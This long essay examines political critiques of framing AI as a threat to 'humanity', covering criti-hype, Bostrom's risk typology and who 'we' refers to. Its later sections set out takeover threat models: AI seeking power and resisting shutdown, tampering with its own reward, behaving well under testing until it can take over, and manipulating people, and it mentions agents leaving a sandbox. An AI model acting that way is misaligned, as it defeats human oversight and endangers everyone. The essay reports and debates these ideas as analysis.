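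In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour explains why anyone would keep building something they think has a 10% chance of killing everybody. He says they use the risk as a justification, arguing that if conscientious people don't build it with proper safeguards, worse people will build it without them. By this reasoning, a higher risk is a reason to give the conscientious company more money.

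Press coverage probably adds to the AI builders' authority. In his Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball found it odd that the September 2026 panic began when a 27-year-old junior researcher resigned. He was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from, and that most assumed the people making the technology must know best. Ball quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

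Emergencies can also make voting seem nonessential. Swyngedouw quoted the scientist James Lovelock, who wondered whether surviving climate change might require "the suspension of democratic government" for a while, as in war. O'Sullivan fears that talk of extinction by AI could have the same effect. He argues that citizens can decide whether the police should use a model to predict crimes without knowing how engineers train it, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

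O'Sullivan's main evidence about the guardians is Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. O'Sullivan concludes from it that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose legal duty was to its mission, removed Altman because it did not think he had been candid. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire him and anyone who came with him. Altman returned within days and most of the board resigned.

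That is too strong. The episode does show that a board with a duty to humanity could not remove a chief executive whom investors and staff wanted to keep. But board members did try, and lost their positions as a result, and many of the employees may have sincerely thought the board was wrong. The recognised experts also don't all build AI. Ball himself mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the danger more freely, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that they would not leave the matter to Anthropic.

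### Two versions of the complaint

The critics agree about the companies, but they make two different claims about the danger. The stronger claim is that the danger is a fiction that serves the industry. The weaker claim is that the danger may be real, but calling it a threat to humanity hides a conflict over who owns and profits from AI.

Those who hold the strong version often use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined in 2021 and defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and objects only that something so powerful must be dangerous, which advertises the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

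The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue agents and disaster get AI companies into the news and impress investors. He compared the idea of a superintelligence turning on people to a science fiction film, and thought the companies posed a greater threat through the damage they do to the environment. He had earlier told readers of his newsletter to worry about what AI was doing to workers and citizens, "not this bullshit about human-like computers enslaving us".

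To establish the strong version, a critic has to show both that the danger does not exist and that warning about it benefits the companies. Seymour is one of the few who argue the first point at any length. He says that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers talk about its "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do. But in the story of human extinction, an unintended goal leads the machine to form further goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Seymour thinks the people who tell this story have mistaken a figure of speech for a real cause.

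Comparing AI to a thermostat is not enough to rule out danger. A chess program has no inner life, but it will sacrifice a pawn to win a queen without being told to. A system is dangerous if it takes harmful steps toward its target, whether or not it wants anything the way a person does. OpenAI's agents took such steps in July when they left the sandbox, though that is a long way from killing everyone.

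The benefit of the warnings to the companies is also less clear than the critics suggest. The warnings may well impress investors. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, the journalist Mark O'Connell (2026) argued that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". But Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" with the American public, so if the warnings are meant to sell AI to the public, they are not working well.

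The critics do not have to think that anyone is lying. According to Phillips, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" on X, but in his essay Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they wrote. He could hold both views if he thinks the belief is sincere but has spread because it is profitable. Ball similarly suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. That may be true, but it makes the strong version harder to test, because its supporters can explain both honest and dishonest warnings.

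For the weak version, a critic has to show only that owners and other people have opposed interests, and that the usual description leads listeners to overlook that conflict. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI could kill everyone, or on whether anyone chose the word "humanity" to mislead. Ball makes this argument when he writes that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities. Serazio makes part of it, since he thinks a warning can be true and still be an advertisement.

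Swyngedouw's theory supports only the weak version, because he thought the climate catastrophe was already under way in some places. ECPS's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism* (2025) summarises a lecture in which he argued that the catastrophe affects people unevenly. A critic who uses his theory to argue that the danger from AI is invented needs a separate argument for that claim. Luccioni and LaCroix lean towards the strong version, since they call the existential risk "inflated" and the feared machine "fictional", but most of what they write about responsibility and ownership would still hold if the machine were real.

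O'Sullivan is harder to classify. He refers to "speculative fiction", but he also credits the theorists of superintelligence with clarifying questions about control and long-term risk. He says his proposals do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. They include making developers demonstrate safety before they release a system and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, which people who fear extinction often ask for too.

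The sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender played a clip of Bernie Sanders on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. He warned that "the human race could lose control" of AI, and said that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train with no brakes. Because he named the owners as well as the species, somebody who held only the weak version of the critique should have had little to complain about. Hanna was still disappointed to see him going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space". She and Bender argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that talk of existential risk is a scam, so naming the billionaires doesn't resolve their objection.

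### What people overlook

One reply to the critics is that a claim can be useful to the person who makes it and still be true. A smoke alarm company profits when people worry about fire, but fire is still a real danger. Phillips made a similar point about the boy who cried wolf. The earlier alarms were false, but a real wolf eventually came, and learning to ignore the boy had made nobody safer.

The history also counts against the idea that the companies invented the danger. In testimony to Canadian legislators, transcribed by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the claim of a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", because the worries began decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Seymour agrees that the fear came first, and writes that it was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015.

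All of this answers the strong version of the argument. A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to give his word less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Anyone who distrusts Altman's warnings can look instead at the arguments and experiments of people who don't work for him. Industries also rarely profit by announcing that their products might kill their customers, and tobacco companies spent decades denying that theirs did.

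A second reply is that "everyone could die" and "a few firms are causing this" can both be true. Coxon made both claims in one post. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes both in its headline and uses the companies' own warning as an argument against them.

The critics can accept this, because their complaint is about what people overlook. Suppose a newspaper reports that a cyclist has died in a collision with a van. The report is true even if the van's driver was drunk, but readers may not wonder about the driver. If the paper reports every such death this way, readers may come to think of these deaths as bad luck. Similarly, someone could read the 2023 statement on extinction "from AI", agree with it, and never ask who was building the AI or why.

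This is a reasonable answer, and it makes the weak version a claim about audiences. Researchers can measure whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from companies and their profits. The effect may differ from one warning to another, since the complaint fits the 2023 statement much better than it fits Coxon's post or Sanders's speech.

The critics' own questions can lead people to overlook things as well. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* proposes asking whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, which is worth asking. But O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question isn't whether human-level AI is coming, "but who benefits from making us believe it is". If such a system might kill people, whether it is coming matters at least as much as who benefits from the belief, and people could answer O'Sullivan's question correctly and still not know whether they were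 in danger.

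## Who the "we" is

A speaker who calls AI a threat to humanity claims that extinction would be bad for everybody. The speaker also claims, usually without saying so, to speak for everybody and to have in mind the lives and losses that other people would name too. When critics ask who "we" are, they mostly attack the claim to speak for everybody, though some write as if they had also refuted the claim about extinction.

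### Schmitt's remark

Suspicion of the word "humanity" is much older than AI. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt adapted a remark by the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". Schmitt argued that humanity cannot fight a war because it has no enemy, at least on this planet. A state that says it is fighting for humanity is still one state fighting another, but it has taken a word that covers both sides. This makes its opponent look like an enemy of the human race, against whom anything is allowed.

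Schmitt had Germany in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he thought the victors of the First World War were using international law to brand any violent German attempt to undo the result as unjust. He preferred the older European arrangement, in which each state went to war on its own judgement and neither side counted as a criminal. After the Nazis took power, he hesitated briefly and then offered them his services as a legal adviser. His career doesn't refute his remark, but it shows that oppressors may also want the word "humanity" discredited, because a persecuted minority with no rights at home has little else to appeal to.

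A superintelligence that escaped control would be the enemy on this planet that Schmitt thought humanity lacked. But his suspicion still applies to whoever volunteers to lead the defence. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that existential risks are "a menace for everybody" and that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major one. This is hard to dispute if the danger is real, since no government has a right to let people on its territory endanger the whole world. But only a few governments are strong enough to override the others, and in practice they would decide what humanity's defence required.

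### Genocide as a local event

Bostrom's typology classes genocide, such as the annihilation of several Indian nations, as local and terminal, along with permanent enslavement. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be a global but endurable danger, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom also lists disasters people have already lived through, including smallpox, Chernobyl and both world wars. He writes that even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

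His two reasons were that these disasters had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness and had not settled the long-term fate of the species. The first is hard to believe of a war that killed tens of millions of people. A later version of the passage, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, keeps the comparison to ripples but gives only the second reason, which is much easier to defend.

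Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to this way of sorting disasters in *Calamity Theory*, a short book of criticism about existential risk. They think "existential" should start from particular people whose existence is precarious, and that reducing existential risk makes sense only as a response to actual suffering, such as that caused by colonialism and racism. They point out that Bostrom would not count the Covid-19 pandemic or the growing misery of a hotter planet as properly existential. They also take up an argument by the theorist Claire Colebrook, who says that Bostrom's real aim is to preserve intelligence, so that the loss of intelligence would be extinction while the loss of a people would be "merely" genocide. On this view, Bostrom ranks the actual destruction of nations below an event that may never happen.

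One reply is that ranking disasters by size does not excuse the smaller ones. Bostrom said that calling a danger endurable did not make it acceptable, and that a short-lived Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. Human extinction would also end the Cherokee, the Armenians and every other people that has survived an attempt to destroy it, so even someone who cared only about one small people's survival would have a reason to prevent it.

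This answers the charge that Bostrom belittles genocide, but people can go beyond description and use a ranking to decide which deaths to accept. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked within this school of thought and now attacks it, gives an example in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* Someone asked Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI). He answered that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", with a sustainable food supply. His answer would allow billions of deaths without specifying who would die.

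Yudkowsky's answer is less monstrous if, like him, you are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, because the people who died in preventing it would have died soon anyway. But if the chance of extinction were 10%, which Evan Hubinger treats as a minimum for the next decade, most of those people might otherwise have lived out their lives. Someone else would be sacrificing them for "humanity" without asking them, based on an estimate they might not share. They could object to that and still agree that extinction would be worse.

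### Whose world is ending

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury raised a similar complaint about climate change in a 2020 article. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, summarises their charge as "false universalism". On this account, prosperous people in the Global North describe the loss of their own way of life as the end of the world, and so push aside environmentalists in the Global South, who have been working on the same problem.

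Some peoples' worlds have already ended. Davidson quotes the Indigenous political theorist Nick Estes, who says "Indigenous people are post-apocalyptic", and the novelist N. K. Jemisin, who describes Black history as one apocalypse after another. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a climate campaigner argues more angrily that today's global civilisation stands on the ashes of others, and that a few white men from a few white nations made nearly all the decisions that led to the present danger.

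This fairly corrects anyone who talks as if catastrophe would be new to human beings. It is a weaker argument against the forecast, because "world" means two things here. The world that Estes's ancestors lost was a way of life, along with a great many of the people who lived it, but some survived, and their descendants can write about it. If AI killed everyone, there would be no survivors to call post-apocalyptic. People whose ancestors met strangers with better weapons and different plans for the land may even have more reason than most to take the warning seriously.

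### Whose future

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), ask whose future the warnings are meant to protect. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their 2024 paper, which traces the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell "TESCREAL". They include transhumanism, which seeks to overcome human limits through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited the ideals of Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper describes two waves of eugenics, an older one that tried to control who had children and a newer one that aims to improve people with technology. Gebru and Torres also argue that AI developers use phrases like "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability while they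 accumulate power.

Ancestry is poor evidence by itself, because many people who want to avoid being killed by a machine have no interest in improving the human stock. Bostrom's own categories are better evidence. One of his four kinds of existential disaster is the "crunch", in which human life continues but people permanently lose the chance to develop into "posthumanity". By this definition, a world where ten billion people live long, free and comfortable lives, generation after generation, but can never become anything else could be an existential disaster, just as everyone's death would be. The people in Chakrabarty's human species at least need a mild climate and a harvest, which Bostrom's "humanity" might one day be able to do without.

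Torres's Truthdig essay separates the two meanings of "existential risk". The first is that everyone dies. Torres says that "of course" readers should care about this, since they and their families would be among the dead. Torres doubts that AI could do this, but that is a disagreement about likelihood. The second is the loss of a future in which posthumans colonise space and trillions of digital people live in computer simulations. Torres doesn't care about losing that future and thinks most people would agree. Torres found almost no thought in this literature about what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want the future to look like.

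So the objection hardly weakens the claim that extinction would be bad for everyone, but it seriously weakens the case for the wider definition. Toby Ord, who defends that definition, doesn't prescribe a particular future. He proposes that once humanity is safe, people should spend a long time working out together what they want before they do anything irreversible. Living people can still choose between an Islamic future, a socialist one and one in space, which is a good reason to keep everyone alive. But someone still has to judge which futures waste humanity's "potential", and a society that had freely chosen to stay small and earthbound could count as a catastrophe.

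Consulting more people would help, but it might not produce a single future everyone could accept. Chipato and Chandler think even influential Indigenous and Black visions of the future can return to the habits of government and assimilation they were meant to escape.

A few people reject the claim about extinction itself. Bostrom noted that his definition assumes it is no worse to be alive than not to exist, and he mentioned the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members hope that people will stop having children. Schuster and Woods describe Colebrook's recent work as criticising any school of thought that campaigns for humanity's indefinite survival. These disagreements about whether the species should continue do little to justify building a dangerous machine, because people killed by an AI would not have consented to it, unlike a species that chose to die out over a century.

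### Who sets the terms

In July 2023, about six weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda that the companies and the taskforce were adopting could not answer the critical questions, and they wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with the results.

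The British taskforce soon gave them an example when it asked in its progress report for "more technical experts and more leading technical organisations", as the Edinburgh Futures Institute noted. Stanford Ethics in Society, in its account of a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, said that community advocacy groups were missing from much of the work on AI safety.

A definition of AI safety can exclude some people from the "we" before any discussion begins. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found that researchers often define the field so that it deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Under such a definition, losing a job or a benefit payment because of a faulty algorithm is not a safety problem, so the people affected have no particular claim to safety funding.

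Some people think this is right. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund said there was an obvious difference between preventing the end of civilisation and checking how diverse a program's pictures of car mechanics are. They do differ, and a researcher can reasonably work on one and ignore the other. But Lazar and Nelson were writing about "current and potential dangers", and their question applies to extinction too. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, who inspects the companies and when a company has to stop, and the engineering doesn't determine those decisions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for international regulation because the danger is so grave, still asks "Whose values should count?" when it discusses the values an AI system ought to have.

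*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some evidence about who gets to answer questions about AI risk. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions more than once and see one another's answers between rounds. Nearly all of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 whose region is listed, 79% were in North America or Europe. Three were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two were in Africa, although those regions together hold more than a quarter of the world's people.

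The panel included fewer company employees than the critics might expect. Only nine members worked for frontier AI companies, against 102 at universities, and more members listed expertise in governance failures than in AI that pursues its own goals. These figures describe only the people one research team recruited, and the panel had no power to decide anything. Still, if experts on AI risk mostly come from the places where AI companies are, they probably don't always know what people elsewhere fear most.

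Politicians now mention threats to particular groups as well as to everyone. At the time of Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to "humanity as a whole" and to individuals, communities and the most vulnerable. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that her speech still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". Naming more of the people at risk is an improvement, but it doesn't include them in the summit's discussions.

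### Four uses of "we"

Bostrom's 2002 article uses "we" for whoever creates a superintelligence, sets its goals and gives it tasks. "When we create the first superintelligent entity", he wrote, "we might make a mistake" in setting its goals, and the machine might then wipe out "humankind". In his example, "we" ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

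The "we" who create the machine are those who build it, a tiny fraction of the world's population. Bostrom wrote "when" and not "if", so somebody must have decided to go ahead. The people who decide are an even smaller group, made up of executives, major investors and the officials who could have stopped the project. The "we" who give the machine its problem are the people who would benefit from the answer, which in a company means its owners and customers. Only "humankind", the people who would die, includes everyone, but readers who belong to none of the other groups can still feel included in each "we".

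This is easy to check by replacing "we" with names. The warning becomes that when Anthropic or OpenAI creates the first superintelligence, its engineers might get the goals wrong, and the machine might kill everyone on Earth. That is just as frightening, but a reader may now wonder who gave Anthropic or OpenAI permission. Bostrom could not have named them in 2002, when neither company existed and nobody was close to building such a machine, so "we" was a reasonable word for whoever might do it one day. Writers who use "we" for the builders today have less excuse, because they can name the companies.

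"Our" can be just as ambiguous. *What Is AI Safety?* quotes a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues which warns that advanced AI may threaten the survival of the human species or lead to "our permanent disempowerment". "Our" correctly refers to the people who would suffer, but the phrase also implies that "we" have power to lose. A closely monitored Amazon warehouse worker may feel already disempowered. She still has some power to lose, though, because she can vote, strike or quit, and a superintelligence that had taken control might take away all three options.

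### When the excluded say "humanity"

The critics go too far if they treat every universal claim as a trick of the powerful. Davidson shows that oppressed people have often talked about the end of the world for their own reasons. Apocalyptic belief inspired Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia in 1831. The Trinidadian socialist C. L. R. James read the Book of Revelation as the work of a Jew under Roman rule who imagined Rome in ruins. Davidson defends such visions "from below" because they help people see that their situation will not improve unless society changes completely. He does not defend apocalypses "from above", which serve those who already have power.

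By that test, a warning signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic looks like an apocalypse from above, although many of the other signatories had no such power. The test is a sensible way to judge a political movement, but it can't show whether a forecast is true. It also fits extinction badly, because extinction would leave no survivors. Turner and James wanted a social order to end so that other people could live in the next one. In "The Comet", a 1920 story by W. E. B. Du Bois that Davidson discusses, a Black man survives a disaster in New York and can at last eat in a hotel that used to turn him away.

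Appeals to a common humanity are a closer comparison. When Black sanitation workers in Memphis went on strike in 1968, they carried signs that read "I Am a Man". Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist who supported Algeria's war of independence, ended *The Wretched of the Earth* by calling for a new start for the sake of Europe, the colonised and humanity. The strikers and Fanon used the universal word because others had left them out of it, so Schmitt's rule that everyone who invokes humanity wants to cheat is wrong.

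OpenAI promises to benefit all of humanity. According to Truthdig, it also hired a contractor that paid Kenyan content moderators as little as $1.32 an hour. One of those moderators could say "AI might kill us all" as truthfully as Sam Altman could. The moderator would have a better claim to speak for most of the world, but Altman is the one who could do something about the risk.

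## The defenders' case: some dangers would spare no one

People who defend the word "humanity" mostly have one outcome in mind, in which a superintelligence that nobody can control kills everyone, including the people who own it, so Sam Altman would die as well as the Kenyan moderator.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim most starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked what the title meant, Soares said he meant literally everybody on the planet.

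A week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, again called this "the most likely outcome". He added that a weaker version of his view, that extinction is at least 10% likely if companies rush to build superintelligence, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He stopped saving for retirement long ago, which suggests that he believes this.

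Yoshua Bengio is more cautious about the odds but fears the same outcome. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems and listed human extinction among the possible results.

### How loss of control could kill everyone

*The Problem*, a statement by MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, begins its argument with the claim that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. Computers run much faster than brains, and engineers can copy a program or give it more chips. An AI that is good at AI research can also help build its successor, which will be better at the same work.

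The next claim is that such a system will pursue goals. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, which requires repeatedly finding ways around obstacles. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win.

MIRI argues that an AI's goals will probably be the wrong ones, because engineers don't write them into the model. Engineers reward behaviour they like, and training leaves the model with whatever internal habits happened to produce that behaviour. Evolution similarly selected people for having as many descendants as possible, but it left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose until people invented junk food. Testing may not reveal the problem, since an AI that understood its situation could behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over.

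Bengio described another way AI could go wrong in a 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Suppose engineers train an AI with a reward, a number that goes up when it does what they want. A sufficiently capable AI might discover that it can break into the computer and set the number itself. The engineers would undo this as soon as they noticed, so the AI would have a reason to make sure they couldn't.

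That reason is an example of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. Swoboda and colleagues list staying in operation, gathering resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping the original goal unchanged. An AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making paper clips would both do worse if someone switched them off. Each would therefore resist correction and seek more power than people had given it.

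MIRI thinks people would lose the resulting conflict. It imagines a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as normal, which comes to about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI admits that technology would not advance ten thousand times as fast, because experiments take time. But it expects that a superintelligence would still develop better weapons than its opponents and hide its intentions until it was sure to win.

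In this argument, people die even if the AI doesn't hate them. As Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect". The AI might want the sunlight, water and land people live on. It might kill them because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals, or its factories might give off so much heat and waste that nothing could live on Earth.

### Where the argument is weakest

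Some people who take AI takeover seriously doubt this last step. One reply to the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. Killing people might gain an AI a billionth of the resources within its reach, or less, and keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept the loss and delay to spare them, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to.

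*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, objects that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips, lay cables and run power stations, so an AI that killed them would soon stop working. It could keep running without them only if machines did all of that work, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. Richards and colleagues therefore expect a long period of automation with many "checkpoints" at which people could see the danger and intervene. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so not everyone who thinks the danger is slight is an opponent of the industry.

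This is a good reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone and then keep running on its own with today's factories. It is less reassuring about an AI that can wait, because companies want to automate mines and factories anyway to save money. A checkpoint helps only if someone who can stop them recognises it and is willing to act. Richards and colleagues also concede that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building what it needed. They propose teaching people to resist manipulation by AI, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That seems optimistic, because a superintelligence would be far cleverer than the fraudsters who send those emails.

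Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a startup that aims to automate work, complained more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares rest their whole argument on theory and parables where readers would expect proof. That is largely fair. Each step is plausible enough to worry about, but several must all be true, and MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90% likely without an aggressive political response is much higher than the argument can support. Even a tenth of that risk could still be far too high.

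### Why money would not help

The claim that such a disaster would spare no one depends on what people could do to survive it, not on how likely the disaster is.

A rich person's money can buy a guard's loyalty, a seat on the last flight or a bunker in New Zealand because other people accept it. A superintelligence that could take what it wanted would have no reason to sell anything, and the guard would be dying too. Bunkers are designed for temporary disasters. If an AI permanently took over the planet's surface, a bunker's owner would eventually run out of food or spare parts, if the bunker weren't dug up first.

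Citizenship wouldn't help much either. An essay published by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future (2026) suggests that some governments might keep control of their own AIs but still fail to protect their people from the pollution and wars that uncontrolled AIs would cause. A superintelligence built on another continent could kill the people of a country that had banned the technology. MIRI says the result would be the same whether a company or an army built the system, in a democracy or a dictatorship.

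Owning the company would probably not protect shareholders from an AI that no longer obeyed its engineers. A share is a legal claim that somebody has to enforce, and such an AI would hardly obey a court. MIRI writes that whoever builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI) doesn't "have" it, because "the ASI has you". It compares the technology to a bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time and kills the person who made it.

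Some economists' reasoning offers a little hope, because in ordinary trade even a much more productive partner gains by dealing with a less productive one. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking the weaker one's resources. Once people had cars, for example, they stopped trading with horses and turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

If the more hopeful guess is right and an AI takeover leaves survivors, there is no obvious reason they would be the shareholders. An AI that ignored property law might spare people who lived somewhere it didn't need, or people it chose for reasons nobody could have predicted. The disaster would still affect people unequally, but the inequality would have little to do with who had owned the company.

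### Three conditions

A danger is fully shared if no one can escape it, it spares no group, and no one can compensate the victims afterwards.

Escape means acting to avoid the danger, such as by buying a vaccine or moving abroad. A group can also be spared without doing anything, because of where its members live or because they gain from the event. Compensation matters because, if the winners could repay the losers, the dispute would be about money. An insurer can pay to replace a house destroyed by a flood, but can't compensate an owner who drowned.

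Here are the three conditions applied to six dangers that people often mention in the same breath:

| Danger | Can anyone escape? | Does it spare any group? | Can anyone compensate the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after loss of control | No | No | No, because nobody is left |
| Engineered pandemic | Some people, by isolating early or getting a vaccine first | Perhaps remote islands, or attackers who have protected themselves | Not the dead, but survivors in part |
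| Nuclear war | Some people, by reaching the far south in time | In one estimate more than 5 billion people die, but Australia can still feed itself | Not the dead, but survivors in part |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Perhaps for a while, by owning AI | AI's owners at first, possibly nobody in the end | Yes, while people can still make governments pay |
| Seizure of power by a small group using AI | A few, by joining the group or fleeing | The rulers and their allies | Only if the rulers choose to, or lose power |
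| Mass job loss | Yes, with savings or work AI can't do | Owners, many of whom gain | Largely, through taxes and payments |

The defence is strong in the first row, extinction. An executive who says that extinction would be everyone's problem is correct, even if critics object to his pay or his politics. The defence is generally weaker in the lower rows, but a gradual loss of influence could eventually affect nearly as many people as extinction would.

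#### Pandemics and nuclear war

AI could cause a pandemic without being superintelligent or escaping anyone's control. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers easily turned an AI system for finding medicines to generating thousands of possible chemical weapons. Similar methods might help someone design a virus, and a chatbot might guide a beginner through making it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says this kind of power is the fundamental danger. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

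A virus that killed every human being would belong in the first row, but one that killed many but not all would not, because people would face very different odds depending on their money, work and passport, as they did with Covid-19. Some could stay at home with filtered air while others drove ambulances, and a government that made its own vaccine could serve its own citizens first.

Even a nuclear war would harm some countries less than others. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and countries stopped trading food. After a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, more than five billion people could die, including most people in those two countries, China and Europe. Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its population, and New Zealand would do better than most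 countries, although the researchers expected refugees to head for both.

The figures depend on how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere, which other modellers dispute. But they are close to E. P. Thompson's 1980 guess that Australia might come through fairly well. They also reverse the usual pattern of who suffers, since a farm worker near Perth could outlive most American billionaires. Latitude might matter more here than money, which was the issue in the climate dispute over lifeboats for the rich.

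#### Losing influence slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise without any machine rebelling. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and film studios need writers and audiences. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each of these institutions will have less reason to care what people want.

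The changes reinforce one another. A firm that keeps its staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI. The firms that grow rich can lobby for laws that suit an automated economy, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those firms is free to do what they ask. Citizens could still vote, but striking or refusing to fight would no longer give them leverage. Every step might be legal and profitable, and after enough of them people might be permanently unable to change course.

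Owners would do well under this arrangement for a long time, so it fails the second condition during the period that matters most politically. Later, they might lose out too. An owner who relies on AI to run his company, advise him and explain what his competitors are doing may in practice just approve its decisions. If he overrules it, he will lose customers to a firm that doesn't. He would then have money but little influence, though many people would still be worse off than he is.

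Kulveit and colleagues' account is harder to test than the story of a sudden takeover because there is no single moment when it would come true. It also assumes that voters wouldn't use their remaining power, for instance to tax AI companies and share out the money. They might well do so. Democracies have taken wealth from powerful industries before, though those industries needed workers.

#### Dictatorship and unemployment

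A dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that did their jobs and always obeyed would remove that protection. A small group that controlled such systems could take over a country, and perhaps the world, without much support from anyone else.

This danger depends on alignment working in the narrow sense that the systems do what the group tells them. It fails the second condition completely, because the rulers would be spared and would have everything they wanted. If nobody could ever remove them, it would also be an existential risk in the wider sense. Calling it a threat to "humanity" would be accurate about most people but would leave out the rulers, who mattered most.

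Mass unemployment meets none of the three conditions. Some people would keep their jobs, shareholders would gain from the savings on wages, and a government could tax those gains to support people who had lost work. Money can't fully replace a job someone loved, but this is a familiar distributional conflict. It isn't an existential risk by either definition, though speakers sometimes include it in general warnings about what AI will do to "us".

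So existential risk includes both a disaster that would kill the owners of AI companies and one that would put them in charge forever. Pointing to extinction defends the word "humanity" only for the first. This is a good reason to say which danger one means, which takes only a few extra words.

### Is the danger a fiction?

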